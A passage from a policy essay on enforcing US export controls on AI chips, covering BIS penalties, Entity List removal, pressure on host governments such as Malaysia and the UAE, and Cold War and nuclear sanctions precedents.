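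Applied Materials was treated leniently even though its conduct was not trivial. BIS had told the company in September 2020 that it needed a licence to supply SMIC. The company applied for licences, but it also sent partly built machines to its South Korean subsidiary, which finished them and shipped them to China. It worried that SMIC would turn to foreign competitors if BIS delayed or refused the licences. The day after the warning from BIS, a managing director told staff to go into "hyper drive" on Korea. Applied Materials (2026) attributes the shipments to a misunderstanding of the rules.

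Applied Materials' size is a more likely explanation. Its revenue was $25.8 billion in the 2022 financial year, about 90 per cent of it from abroad, and the fine was less than four days' revenue. A denial order would have been far worse, and Bass, Berry & Sims' *Export Enforcement Update* (2026) calls it "effectively the death penalty" for such a company. Applied Materials has claimed that its technology is in every semiconductor factory. If so, a ban would also have cut off equipment and repairs to the factories that make Nvidia's chips.

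BIS did little to advertise the threat. Its press release (BIS, 2026) announced the fine and the audits but did not mention the denial order, which is odd if BIS wanted other exporters to take notice. The lawyers McBride and Dibble (2026) say in *$253M Settlement Raises the Bar on Re-Exports* that BIS increasingly combines suspended denials with audits and large fines. They see this as a way to keep leverage over a company after it has paid.

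Seagate, an American maker of hard drives, had received similar treatment three years earlier. According to BIS (2023), Seagate sent the Chinese company Huawei more than 7.4 million drives, worth $1.1 billion, without the required licences. BIS imposed a $300 million fine, several years of audits and a suspended five-year denial order. The fine was more than twice BIS's estimate of Seagate's profit from the sales, but about 14 per cent of the maximum if that is calculated as twice the value of all the drives.

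Only two other companies made hard drives, and both had stopped selling to Huawei. Excluding Seagate would have hurt its rivals' customers as well as its own, because the two remaining companies probably could not have replaced its output quickly. Seagate had also won business from these rivals by breaking rules that they obeyed. A rival that saw Seagate keep its export privileges might have regretted complying, though the fine probably exceeded what Seagate gained.

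The companies with the most to lose from exclusion are often the hardest for BIS to exclude. BIS can easily cut off a small reseller, but a small reseller may have little lawful business to protect. The threat probably works best on companies between these extremes, such as a cloud company that needs Nvidia's chips to grow but whose customers could switch to a competitor.

### Automatic penalties and official discretion

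Congress could make the threat more believable by taking the decision away from officials. Schelling compares such a commitment to a trip-wire, which goes off when someone crosses it, whatever anyone wants at that point. A law could require BIS to exclude a company once it has proved that the company deliberately diverted AI chips. A President could not then end the ban by instructing the Commerce Department to lift it.

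The ZTE and Applied Materials orders do not work like this. The official who signed the order activating ZTE's denial described the decision as "within my discretion", and the replacement order again sets out what BIS "may" do. The company knows roughly what would put it at risk, but it can still hope to persuade BIS not to act.

An automatic penalty has its own credibility problem, because officials can avoid triggering it. If proving a violation had obliged BIS to ban Applied Materials from exporting, BIS would have had a strong incentive to accept a lesser charge. The law would look severe, but companies would learn that BIS never made the finding required for a ban against an important exporter.

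With a precise trigger, buyers also know how much they can get away with. Schelling describes a child who has been told not to go in the water. He sits and dips his feet in, then stands up, then wades, until his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. If the law excluded companies for diverting 100 chips, some would divert 90. Schelling suggests that occasional, unpredictable responses to small violations can discourage this, which is an argument for leaving BIS some discretion below the threshold. A fine for every diverted chip would discourage the same behaviour with less risk of ruining a company over a minor offence.

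Writing a penalty into law can also make the promise of relief harder to keep. Pauly's example is South Africa in the 1980s, which faced American pressure over both its nuclear programme and apartheid. The Reagan administration tried to separate the two, so that concessions on nuclear weapons could bring some relief. Congress then passed broad sanctions over apartheid, and South Africa's leaders saw no prospect of ending them by giving way on nuclear weapons. A chip law could have the same defect if it imposed an exclusion for diverting chips but let Congress keep it in place over other grievances.

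The better design is a law that sets out both the threat and the promise. It would reserve automatic exclusion for deliberate, large-scale diversion, state what a company must do to regain access, and require BIS to restore access once the company had done it. The President could still waive the penalty but would have to explain why publicly. Waivers would weaken the threat, but less than a quiet settlement whose terms other companies can't predict.

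### How a company regains access

A denial order eventually expires, but a company stays on the Entity List until every member of the committee that runs the list agrees to remove it. Torres Trade Law says the review has no fixed timetable and can take several months or more. The paperwork takes far less time, about 15 hours per request by the official estimate reported in PolicyRisk's *Commerce Seeks Input on Entity List Removal Requests* (2026).

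BIS also keeps an Unverified List, which imposes lighter restrictions. A company can usually leave that list by cooperating with an end-use check, so it knows what BIS wants and can provide it.

Removal from the Entity List has been rare recently. According to Miller & Chevalier (2026), BIS added 143 entities between March and October 2025 and removed one in November. It removed no others in the first half of 2026. These figures do not show how many companies applied for removal or how many deserved it, so they cannot be read as a success rate. Still, a listed company would have found very few examples of others that had earned removal.

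The November removal is the most encouraging of them. KPMG's *U.S. BIS removes entity, aliases from Entity List* (2025) says that the committee removed an entity listed under China after it promised to improve its export compliance. In 2017, BIS's *Removal of Certain Persons From the Entity List* also removed seven parties, in places including Germany, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, after each had requested removal.

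The reason for a removal sometimes has more to do with a company's government than with the company. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed three Indian entities in January 2025 and linked the decision to closer cooperation with India on critical minerals and clean energy. Its head at the time, Alan Estevez, described such removals as "incentives for working with the U.S." This gives governments a reason to cooperate, but a company whose government is on bad terms with Washington may conclude that its own conduct matters little.

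A company that is permanently excluded has nothing more to lose from breaking the rules. Pauly found this reasoning in Iraq in the 1990s, where officials came to believe that compliance would never end the sanctions. Saddam Hussein told his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. An excluded data centre company is in a similar position if it still owns chips that buyers in China want. It can sell them at a large profit, and BIS has already used exclusion, its main threat.

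For the invented company, permanent exclusion would cost $360 million and a three-year exclusion $97.6 million, so the prospect of returning after three years is an incentive worth $262.4 million. Suppose the company could gain $50 million by diverting chips it already owns, but would never regain access if BIS caught it. With a 50 per cent chance of detection, it would have reason to obey if it thought its chance of returning after three years was above 38 per cent. If it thought the chance was one in ten, it would divert the chips.

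Permanent exclusion therefore does the most to deter a first violation but gives a company the least reason to cooperate afterwards. BIS can keep much of the deterrence and still encourage cooperation by setting a long exclusion that the company can shorten through good conduct. The conditions should be things the company can do and BIS can check, such as accounting for every chip by serial number, dismissing the managers responsible and admitting inspectors without notice. If BIS only tells a company to become trustworthy, the company will not know what is required and may reasonably suspect that BIS will ask for more each time it complies.

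ZTE's escrow account shows how BIS can make such a promise concrete. The account holds $400 million in an American bank. BIS can take the money if ZTE breaks the agreement, and ZTE gets it back if it commits no violations for ten years. The Commerce Department's review of the bribery allegations could decide whether ZTE gets the money back.

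## Holding a host government responsible for its companies

Malaysian officials can search a warehouse in Johor, seize what they find and put the owner on trial. BIS can't raid the warehouse itself, and it may struggle even to visit without the Malaysian government's help. With the November 2026 rule, BIS is trying to get governments to use their powers by threatening countries that "tolerate evasion" with the loss of future chips.

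The reasoning has four steps:

1. A host government can license, inspect and prosecute companies that American officials can't easily reach.
2. The government wants future American chips enough to accept some cost to keep getting them.
3. It expects to lose them if it lets its companies divert chips, and to keep them if it polices the companies.
4. Its policing reduces diversion.

Suppose that losing American chips would cost a country $10 billion. Policing its data centres would cost $200 million and drive away Chinese business worth another $1 billion. The government gains only if policing lowers the chance of losing the chips by more than 12 percentage points ($1.2 billion ÷ $10 billion). With good inspectors, it might manage that easily. With poor ones, it might lower the chance by only 2 points, and the threatened loss would have to exceed $60 billion for policing to be worthwhile. A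 harsher threat can therefore persuade a government that doesn't care much about smuggling to police it, but has little effect if the government can't find the smugglers.

### Powers that only the host has

*Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that Indonesian officials raided the office of Megaspeed's local subsidiary earlier in the year, as part of an inquiry the FBI had requested. They found unused server racks with the AI chips missing, which suggests that nobody had installed the chips there. American investigators would have had great difficulty getting that evidence themselves, but it came too late to stop the chips from going elsewhere.

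A host government can also restrict access to services that BIS doesn't control. After BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, Malaysia's trade ministry had the country's investment agency tell data centre operators not to host them, lease them space or serve them, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). This advice went further than the Entity List, which restricts the supply of American goods but doesn't stop a Malaysian landlord from renting the companies an empty hall.

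However, a government can only prosecute what its own law forbids. Malaysia partly closed this gap in July 2025 by requiring a permit to export high-performance American AI chips or move them through the country. Shipping them without a permit now breaks Malaysian law, so Malaysian prosecutors can bring a case against a smuggler without having to enforce American rules.

Singapore has used fraud law instead. In February 2025 it charged three men with deceiving server suppliers about who would use the equipment. A fraud charge requires a lie, so it wouldn't apply to a company that told its supplier the truth and then changed its plans. That may help explain why Singapore's police barred Megaspeed's chief executive from the country without finding an offence. Neither the Malaysian permit nor a fraud charge is an obvious way to stop an operator from renting computing power to a Chinese company,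 because the operator can do so without exporting a chip or lying to anyone.

### What the host stands to lose

Malaysia values its chip supply. Mustaffa reports that in the first nine months of 2026 the country approved 86 data centre and cloud computing projects worth 123.5 billion ringgit (roughly US$30 billion), which made up 35.2 per cent of all the investment it approved. If American chips stopped arriving, many of those projects would have little computing hardware to install.

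But some of the same investment depends on Chinese customers. Okun and Viterale (2026), in *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies*, observe that companies in Malaysia and Singapore have tried to be part of both the American and Chinese technology industries. China was also one of Malaysia's largest foreign investors in those nine months, investing about 38 billion ringgit, compared with 60 billion from the United States. A former manager of a Malaysian data centre project told Mustaffa that up to half of the capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen" because of the new rules. This is one anonymous person's guess, but if it is roughly right, a government that polices its companies strictly will lose a good part of the investment boom that made it want the chips.

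Under the November rule, operators now need an American licence to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, so the host will lose some of that business whether or not it enforces the rules. It therefore loses less by enforcing them than it would have a year earlier. But the business that remains is more likely to be illegal, and harder for the host's inspectors to find.

The exemption for companies with American headquarters also weakens the threat. If BIS refused every local buyer in Malaysia, American companies could still buy land and electricity there. Suppose American companies account for 60 per cent of the potential loss in the invented country and stay exempt. The loss then falls from $10 billion to $4 billion, and policing is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a penalty by more than 30 percentage points.

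The companies left exposed are the host country's own, and losing them may worry a minister who has promised a national AI industry more than the financial loss alone would. BIS could also strengthen the threat by dropping the exemption when it penalises a country. But that would hurt American cloud companies, which would lobby against it, so the host would have reason to doubt that BIS would do it.

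### Telling a government that won't act from one that can't

A government tolerates evasion if it knows about a violation, or has avoided finding out, and could act but doesn't. Smuggling on its territory isn't enough to show this. Smuggling happens in the United States too, where prosecutors have accused people of relabelling Nvidia chips in warehouses.

Some kinds of evidence would suggest that a government is tolerating chip smuggling by its companies. The government might receive a company's name and the serial numbers of missing chips, then open no inquiry. Officials might warn a company before an inspection, or keep giving it tax breaks after learning what it had done. Customs officers might regularly catch smuggled fuel and cigarettes but never find a server, though officers who miss all three are probably just bad at finding contraband.

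The total amount of diversion is a much less reliable guide. It can rise because the price of chips in Shenzhen has tripled, or because a neighbouring country has tightened its checks and the smugglers have moved.

A better test is for the United States to offer evidence and help, then see how the government uses them. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, came close to inviting such a test on 18 November, when he said Malaysia had received no evidence that data centre tenants had re-exported chips in breach of American rules. He wanted names and shipping manifests before acting. "We cannot simply accuse," he said, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). If Washington has such evidence, it could hand it over, and a government that lacked only information should then start to bring cases.

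Malaysia could also have investigated without waiting for evidence from the United States. The gap between its recorded server exports to China and China's recorded imports is large enough to justify an investigation, though some of it may have an innocent explanation. Under US export law, a company can't escape blame by choosing not to look. It would be reasonable to hold governments to a similar standard, but harder to apply it, since a ministry that didn't investigate may have been busy with other work.

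Washington also has to help the host government investigate. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, reports that Singapore's home affairs ministry accused the US Justice Department and the FBI of giving its investigators little help despite repeated requests, especially over Super Micro. American prosecutors may have wanted to protect their own case. But BIS couldn't fairly treat a slow prosecution in Singapore as toleration if American agencies were withholding the evidence.

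### The end-use check policy of October 2022

BIS has made companies' access depend on their government's conduct before, but under a much narrower test. American officials need the Chinese commerce ministry to arrange visits to confirm that a buyer in China is genuine and that its goods are where they should be. The ministry often took a long time to arrange them. Nikakhtar, a former Commerce Department official, told Export Compliance Daily (2022) that the ministry "constrained" the checks and sometimes allowed only half a day for one.

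On 7 October 2022 BIS set two deadlines for host governments. If a government's inaction prevented a check for 60 days after BIS requested it, BIS could put the company on the Unverified List. Exporters can still supply a listed company, but they can't use licence exceptions, and the company has to sign a statement before it receives goods that don't need a licence. If the government kept blocking the check for another 60 days, BIS would begin the process of moving the company to the Entity List. The law firm Akin Gump explains in *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* that the second period started at once for companies already on the Unverified List. Beijing therefore had until early December to let inspectors check the Chinese companies on it.

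The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acknowledged in *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022) that a company can be added to the Entity List because of circumstances "outside of its own control", such as its government's refusal to allow a check. On the day it announced this policy, BIS added 31 Chinese companies and institutions to the Unverified List and removed nine that it had been able to verify.

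China began to schedule the visits. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Unverified List and the Entity List* (2022), published ten weeks later, removed 26 more Chinese parties from the Unverified List after the bureau verified them. The bureau removed another 27 in August 2023 and four that December, for a total of 57 since the policy began.

Russia responded differently. The Bureau of Industry and Security moved nine Russian parties to the Entity List in December 2022 because checks on them were still blocked (*Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List*, 2022). The United States had already cut Russia off from a wide range of technology after the invasion of Ukraine, so Russia had little left to protect by cooperating, while China still had a great deal of lawful trade to lose. Both countries' behavior fits the argument, though two cases are too few to settle it.

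In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce to Remove 33 Parties from the Unverified List* (2023), officials said the policy had "led directly" to the scheduling of checks in China. They had an interest in claiming credit, but the timing supports them. This is the best evidence that a threat to companies' supplies can change what their government does.

This case is weaker evidence that threatening governments over smuggling would work. Beijing only had to arrange some visits, not prosecute anyone or turn away business, and BIS could tell at once whether it had complied. A government that wants to stop "tolerating evasion" has to do much more, and neither side can be sure when it has done enough. The visits also did not lead Beijing to act against chip smuggling, which Chinese law still allows.

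Cooperation also remained incomplete. In December 2023 BIS added another 13 Chinese companies that it couldn't verify to the Unverified List (Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 13 Chinese Companies to Unverified List* (2023)). The second deadline may have been less firm than it sounded. Ningbo III Lasers, one of the 31 parties listed in October 2022, stayed on the list for 14 months before BIS removed it (Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Removes 4 Chinese Companies From Unverified List* (2023)). BIS never moved it to the Entity List. Perhaps the original problem was the company's paperwork and the deadline didn't apply.

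In December 2022, BIS moved two other Chinese companies, the memory-chip maker Yangtze Memory Technologies and the equipment maker Shanghai Micro Electronics, from the Unverified List to the more restrictive Entity List, for reasons it described as unrelated to end-use checks. A government that cooperates with such checks can still see its companies lose access for other reasons.

### Chips for the Gulf in instalments

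The United States set conditions before it supplied chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips, or their equivalent, to two companies, one in each country. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) reports that the UAE accepted American security and compliance conditions, which included removing Huawei equipment. The UAE also promised to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over ten years.

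The approval was large for a first instalment. If each chip was as powerful as a B200, the total came to about 1.27 billion TPP, around four-fifths of what the two countries together could have received in three years under the caps in the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule.

Supplying chips in instalments lets the United States pressure a government without ever announcing a threat. If the government stops meeting the conditions, the Commerce Department can take longer to approve the next licence. This applies the lending limit from the debt literature to a country. But 35,000 chips would fill about 4,375 servers, and at the price gaps of autumn 2026, diverting them all would bring a gross gain of between $3.5 billion and $10.7 billion. Selling that many would bring the price down, and nobody could hide the loss for long. A smaller leak would be easier to hide, so the United States still needs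 to inspect the first instalment and can't rely on the threat to withhold the second.

Removing Huawei equipment was a real concession that an inspector can confirm. It shows that the UAE wanted the chips enough to give something up, which supports the second step of the argument, but it doesn't show whether the UAE would catch a smuggler.

The investment promise is less helpful. It is unrelated to diversion, and a government that gets chips partly by promising money may expect to settle a later violation with money too. ZTE's $1 billion settlement would encourage that expectation.

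In early 2026 BIS considered extending this pattern worldwide. Under a leaked draft, buyers of fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have faced the lightest checks, and larger buyers would have needed approval before applying for a licence. For a project with more than 200,000 chips, the host government would have had to give security assurances, and the recipient would have had to invest in American AI. The administration withdrew the draft on 13 March, after a White House official told Axios that it didn't reflect the President's position.

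Under the draft, governments would at least have known what they had to do to qualify for the largest shipments. Without it, each government negotiates separately with Washington. The November rule restored the licence requirement for Country Group D:4, which includes the UAE and Saudi Arabia, so Washington can reconsider the terms each time either country's companies want more chips.

### Southeast Asia after the November rule

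Malaysia reacted quickly to the Megaspeed affair. On 12 November its trade minister said the government was considering a law to let it monitor data centres, including their use of high-performance chips (AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026)). Ang reports that a day later the trade ministry said it was checking with customs whether any chips brought into Malaysia had since left. The scandal or fear of what Washington would do next may have prompted these steps, but the text of the new rule can't have, because BIS didn't release it until 16 November.

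After the rule came out, Johari told data centre operators to comply. He also said Malaysia would ask Washington to clarify the licensing requirements, and then notify all 117 approved data centre projects (Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026)). BIS listed Megaspeed a few days later, and the ministry began preparing its advice to operators within about a day (Tan's *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026)).

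So the threat, or the publicity around it, has changed what the Malaysian government says and has set some officials to work, but there is no sign yet that less hardware is leaving. One law is still under consideration, so nothing can be inspected under it yet. In November 2026, 16 months after it began requiring permits to export chips, the ministry was still trying to find out whether chips had left the country. If the permits were working well, it should have had much of the answer on file.

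Epoch AI's estimates aren't encouraging either, since they show that smuggling into China grew between 2024 and 2025. But they cover every smuggling route, and some of the increase may have come before Malaysia introduced its permits in July 2025, so they don't show that the permits failed. Malaysia's records of how many permits it has refused and how many unlicensed shipments it has stopped would be better evidence. A narrower gap between Malaysian and Chinese trade statistics would also be useful evidence, provided smugglers hadn't just changed the labels on their shipments.

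Lenders may help the government enforce the rules. Samuel Tan, who runs a property consultancy, told Mustaffa that investors in Johor had become more selective, and that projects without a clear way to comply with American rules could have trouble raising money. A bank that wants to be repaid has good reason to ask who a data centre's customers are, but less reason to ask what happens to the servers after the loan is paid off.

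Two Singaporean ministries responded in a joint statement that they did "not condone" companies that used their links with Singapore to break other countries' laws, but they promised to act only against those "who flout our laws". Singapore hasn't committed to enforcing American export controls as such. It also wants something in return for being a reliable host. The ministries said they were exploring "trusted access" for Singaporean companies with the US authorities, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026).

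Other governments in the region took a cooperative tone. Thailand's vice minister for commerce said her country didn't want to be a hub for shipping American goods on to China, and promised to scrutinise data centres more closely. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking industry about its effects.

Indonesia is the most awkward case for BIS because its officials had raided a company for the FBI, yet the country got the same precautionary licence requirement as the other four. Indonesia could fairly question what it gained by cooperating. BIS could respond by easing the requirement for governments that take steps it can check, such as admitting inspectors within a fixed number of days. The 2022 policy worked with a similar condition.

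### Punishing every company for one company's violation

When BIS penalises a country, an honest data centre operator can lose its chip supply because of a smuggler it has no connection to. Critics can reasonably call this collective punishment. Punishing honest operators also weakens deterrence, just as excluding an innocent company by mistake does.

Suppose the invented cloud company from earlier has 19 competitors in the same country, each with a 3 per cent chance of being caught diverting chips, and that one such case is enough for BIS to cut off the whole country for three years. The company then has a 44 per cent chance of losing its supply even if it obeys every rule. Deterring it from diverting chips would require a chance of detection above 91 per cent, compared with 51 per cent without the national penalty.

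Threatening to exclude the whole country therefore gives the government more reason to stop diversion but gives companies less reason to avoid it. The government has to offset this with penalties that fall only on the guilty, such as prison or confiscation. If it is too weak to impose them, the threat may make the problem worse.

Companies that share a penalty might watch one another. In a small industry, operators may well know which competitor is ordering more servers than it has room for. But Malaysia has 117 approved projects, and the firms most likely to smuggle are often shell companies that other operators have never dealt with.

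The best defence of a national penalty is that BIS sometimes can't tell honest companies from dishonest ones. If a government keeps inspectors out, every buyer in the country becomes a risk, and BIS has no fairer way to limit that risk. This argument is much weaker when the government lets inspectors in, because BIS can then judge companies separately.

BIS could keep most of the pressure on the host government and do less harm by changing who qualifies for the exemption. A Malaysian operator can't earn it, however good its record is. If any company could qualify by accounting for its chips and opening its customer records to auditors, honest local firms could escape the national penalty. The government would still want to avoid the penalty, since audits are burdensome and some of its companies would fail them.

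### The objection from sovereignty

Some governments may share the aim but object to the method. Fudan University argues that the draft rule of early 2026 could have let American officials enter foreign data centres, inspect the servers and read operating logs. The data centres would then have been, in practice, a US "enclave" on the host's soil. Operators would also have had to identify their customers or go without chips.

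Fudan is a Chinese university, and China benefits when other governments resist American controls, but Saif Khan, a former national security official in the Biden administration, made a related criticism. He agreed that the draft could limit the spread of the technology, but thought its licence requirements were broad enough to raise concerns about using the controls as "negotiation leverage with allies". A host government that suspects the real aim is a better trade deal has less reason to believe that policing its companies will satisfy Washington.

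As defenders of the controls can point out, no country has a right to buy American chips, and a government that dislikes the conditions can refuse them. But when nobody else sells chips as good, a government that refuses has to make do with worse ones. Governments will probably accept the conditions and resent them, and officials who resent a rule can find many quiet ways to enforce it badly.

Indonesia's own officials raided Megaspeed's subsidiary, so Indonesia kept control of what happened on its territory. But when a host country does its own inspections, Washington has to trust what the inspectors report. Joint visits, like the one American and Singaporean officials made to Megaspeed, would reduce that problem.

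## Earlier threats to cut off governments and what they achieved

The United States threatened to cut off governments' supplies of technology long before AI chips existed. The closest parallel is the Cold War embargo on the Soviet bloc, which the United States and its allies coordinated through CoCom, a committee that listed goods its members would not sell to communist countries. The neutral countries of Sweden, Switzerland, Austria and Finland stayed outside CoCom. They bought Western technology and also traded with the East, so embargoed computers could reach Moscow through Vienna, much as servers can now reach Shenzhen through Johor.

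### Sweden and Switzerland in 1951

Sweden and Switzerland both refused to join CoCom, saying membership would compromise their neutrality. *No room for neutrality?* (Jensen-Eriksen, 2019) describes how Washington largely secured their cooperation anyway. In October 1950 Sweden agreed to stop re-exporting Western strategic goods to the Soviet Union. The Americans also wanted Sweden to limit exports of strategic goods it made itself, and began to restrict and delay sales of strategic materials to Swedish buyers. In June 1951 Sweden gave unofficial assurances that it would avoid selling such goods to the East where possible.

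Switzerland offered to hold its strategic exports to Eastern Europe at their 1949–50 level. The offer satisfied Britain and France but not the United States, which blocked many Swiss purchases of essential American goods. In July 1951 the Swiss accepted a lower limit in an oral "gentlemen's agreement".

The neutrals had their own reasons to cooperate. A British diplomat suspected that the Swiss were "genuinely anxious not to help the Russians". That motive would explain the first Swedish and Swiss offers better than the later ones, which came only after American supplies had slowed.

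### Austria's slow concessions

American pressure on neutral countries eased in the 1960s and 1970s, then returned under President Reagan. In the autumn of 1982, two Pentagon officials publicly described Austria as a gateway for strategic technology to the Soviet bloc. The Commerce Department then restricted export licences for Austria, according to Rathkolb's *Austria* (2006). The US government put at risk a chip factory that the Austrian steelmaker VOEST was planning with an American partner by attaching strict conditions to the licences it needed. In 1984, American officials warned the Austrians that they would be left with only "pastries and 1950s machinery" if they did not tighten their controls.

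Austria passed a law on re-exports that December. It covered imported goods on the CoCom lists, but Austria refused to adopt the lists formally or to restrict technology made in Austria. The law also left a gap for goods passing through the country. According to American briefing notes from 1987, quoted by Rathkolb, Austrian officials had "bent the rules" to stop some of these shipments. The same improvised approach had failed the year before, when much of a large consignment of computer equipment reached Eastern Europe.

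In July 1987, Austria agreed to control goods in transit. A further change in the law in 1988, more than five years after the Pentagon's accusation, extended the controls to Austrian-made technology and gave officials access to transit goods. With a similar delay in the chip trade, a buyer in China could obtain several generations of hardware while a host government closed one gap after another.

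The timing suggests that outside pressure was decisive. *Austria* (1986), an English translation of the December 1984 law, notes that Switzerland took similar steps in December 1985 and Sweden in February 1986. Three neutral countries are unlikely to have acted independently within 15 months. Barisitz and Fink describe Austria's 1988 controls as "autonomous", but say that they were meant to safeguard access to foreign high technology. If so, Austria was still responding to the threat.

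Austria also had less to give up than its reputation suggested. Stankovsky (1990), in *Austria and COCOM*, found that Austria sold little technology to the East by international standards. A country that earned more from the trade might have held out longer.

### The freeze on Finland

In 1986 the United States froze export licences for Finland because of one company's contract. *The Northern Front in the Technological Cold War* (Jensen-Eriksen, 2019) reconstructs the case from Finnish archives. Rauma-Repola, a Finnish industrial group, had agreed to build the Soviet Academy of Sciences two submersibles that could dive to six kilometres. It could build them without parts on the CoCom lists, and it estimated that it had held about a dozen meetings with CIA officers, who raised no objection. The officers seem to have doubted that the steel hull would survive the pressure.

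In February 1986, the US government changed its mind. Its experts feared that the Soviet Union would use the submersibles to cut communications cables and remove equipment that tracked Soviet submarines. When Rauma-Repola refused to break its contract, the American ambassador told President Koivisto that the United States had stopped processing licences for goods bound for Finland until the case was settled. Finnish industry needed Western components, so the halt also threatened companies that had nothing to do with submersibles.

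Koivisto replied that his government had no legal power over a private company's sale of Finnish technology. By June 1987, however, Finland had found a way to exercise some control over such sales. Rauma-Repola delivered the two submersibles late and with reduced performance, and took no more orders. The Finnish industry confederation agreed to screen export applications and to alert the American embassy to planned sales of sensitive technology, including technology made in Finland. The two governments recorded this in letters, which let Finland say it had signed no formal agreement.

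Finland had refused to limit sales of its own strategic goods in the 1950s, so this was a real change, which the freeze probably helped to cause. But the case is much weaker evidence that a threat reduces re-exports. Finland's security police had been working against Soviet technology smuggling since the 1970s. In 1979 they thought "substantial amounts" of embargoed goods were passing through the country, while American officials said repeatedly that there had been no substantial leakage in the mid-1980s. If both assessments were right, most of the improvement came before the freeze.

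Jensen-Eriksen also stresses that the Finns wanted closer ties with the West and benefited from agreeing. Under section 5(k) of a 1985 American law, a neutral country with controls comparable to CoCom's could buy American technology as easily as a CoCom member. Officials called this "Gold Card" status. Switzerland received it first and Finland second, and Sweden complained when it was left at a disadvantage. Once one neutral country had qualified, the others had a commercial reason to follow.

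Finland's industry was also unusually easy to police. Its trade with the Soviet Union ran through official quotas, the central bank handled the payments, and a few large exporters did most of the selling. Those exporters had far more to lose from an American cut-off than they could earn from a forbidden sale. Several smaller firms with little Western business to protect sold embargoed goods anyway, and the chip trade has many more companies of that kind.

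### Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg

Japan and Norway belonged to CoCom, but companies in both countries broke its rules. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese subsidiary of Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union large milling machines for making ship propellers. Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, supplied the computer controls. American officials said the machines had helped make Soviet submarines quieter and harder to track.

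In August 1988, Congress passed a trade act that for three years barred imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm and stopped the US government from buying from either company or its parent. These penalties restricted what the companies could sell to Americans but left them free to buy American technology, so they were not exclusion in the sense used here. *Europe Chafes At U.S. Moves To Curb Exports*, a 1984 news article, reported that the Reagan administration was already seeking authority to close the American market to companies that broke its export controls, and that European governments thought this unfair.

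Japan tightened its export law in September 1987, raising the maximum prison sentence from three years to five. Congress did not impose its penalties until 11 months later, but the threat of them might have prompted the change, because the Senate had already voted that summer for a much broader ban on Toshiba's products. The timing does not prove that the threat worked, because Japan had other reasons to act. It relied on the United States for its defence, the affair had embarrassed it, and the two countries were in a wider trade dispute.

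Congress then imposed penalties even though Japan had changed its law. The penalties were milder than those in the Senate's first version, so cooperation may have helped somewhat. But another government could have concluded that tightening its own law would not spare its companies.

### Arms sales and the embargo on Turkey

American arms law comes closer to exclusion than the Toshiba penalties do. Under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, a government that substantially violates the terms on which it received American weapons becomes ineligible for more. Such violations include using the weapons for a forbidden purpose and transferring them without permission, which is the equivalent of diverting a chip. Either the President or Congress can determine that a violation has occurred. The government becomes eligible again once the President determines that the violation has stopped and accepts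 the government's assurances that it won't happen again.

The best-known test took place under earlier laws with similar conditions. In 1974 Turkey, which relied on the United States for most of its arms, invaded Cyprus using American weapons it had received for self-defence. Congress voted to cut off supplies until there was progress towards a settlement in Cyprus, including over Turkey's troops there. President Ford opposed the embargo and vetoed two earlier versions, so Turkey had some reason to doubt that it would happen or last. The embargo began in February 1975.

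Turkey did not withdraw from Cyprus. That July it took control of American installations on its territory, including listening posts that monitored the Soviet Union, and stopped their work, though it let NATO operations continue at the Incirlik air base. Congress relaxed the embargo within months and ended it in 1978, while Turkish troops were still in Cyprus. In the meantime Turkey had begun building up its own arms industry. Aselsan, a military electronics company founded in 1975, is still one of the country's largest arms makers.

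The embargo on Turkey did not achieve its main demand, but it is a poor guide to whether dependence on a supplier matters. Turkey regarded Cyprus as a question of national security, and few governments would give up a military position to obtain spare parts. Inspecting warehouses would be a much smaller concession for Malaysia. Turkey was also able to retaliate against the United States, and it did so. The Gulf states have similar leverage because they host American forces. Malaysia has less, although it packages and tests many of the chips that American companies sell.

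### Nuclear supply

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 requires the United States to end nuclear exports to any country without recognised nuclear weapons that explodes a nuclear device, abandons international safeguards or materially violates them. Safeguards are the inspections and accounts that show whether nuclear material has gone into weapons. The President can waive the cut-off if ending exports would seriously harm American efforts against proliferation or endanger national security.

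The act also required most buyers to open all their nuclear facilities to inspection. India refused, even though its power station at Tarapur depended on American fuel. President Carter still approved further shipments in 1980, and in 1982 the United States let France take over the supply. India kept its uninspected facilities and its fuel. The cut-off written into law did little here because the President was willing to make an exception and another supplier was available.

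Miller (2014), a political scientist, argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that the wider policy worked much better than such cases suggest. He studied a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, compiled a set of American non-proliferation sanctions, and examined the South Korean and Taiwanese weapons programmes in detail. He found that since the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat credible, sanctions have done little to stop programmes already under way but have deterred other countries from starting them.

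A sanctions policy can prevent most weapons programmes even if sanctions usually fail once imposed. Suppose 20 governments consider building a bomb. The threat of sanctions deters the 16 that depend most on the United States. The other four go ahead, and sanctions stop one of them. Counting only the sanctions imposed gives a success rate of 25 per cent, although the policy prevented or ended 17 of the 20 programmes.

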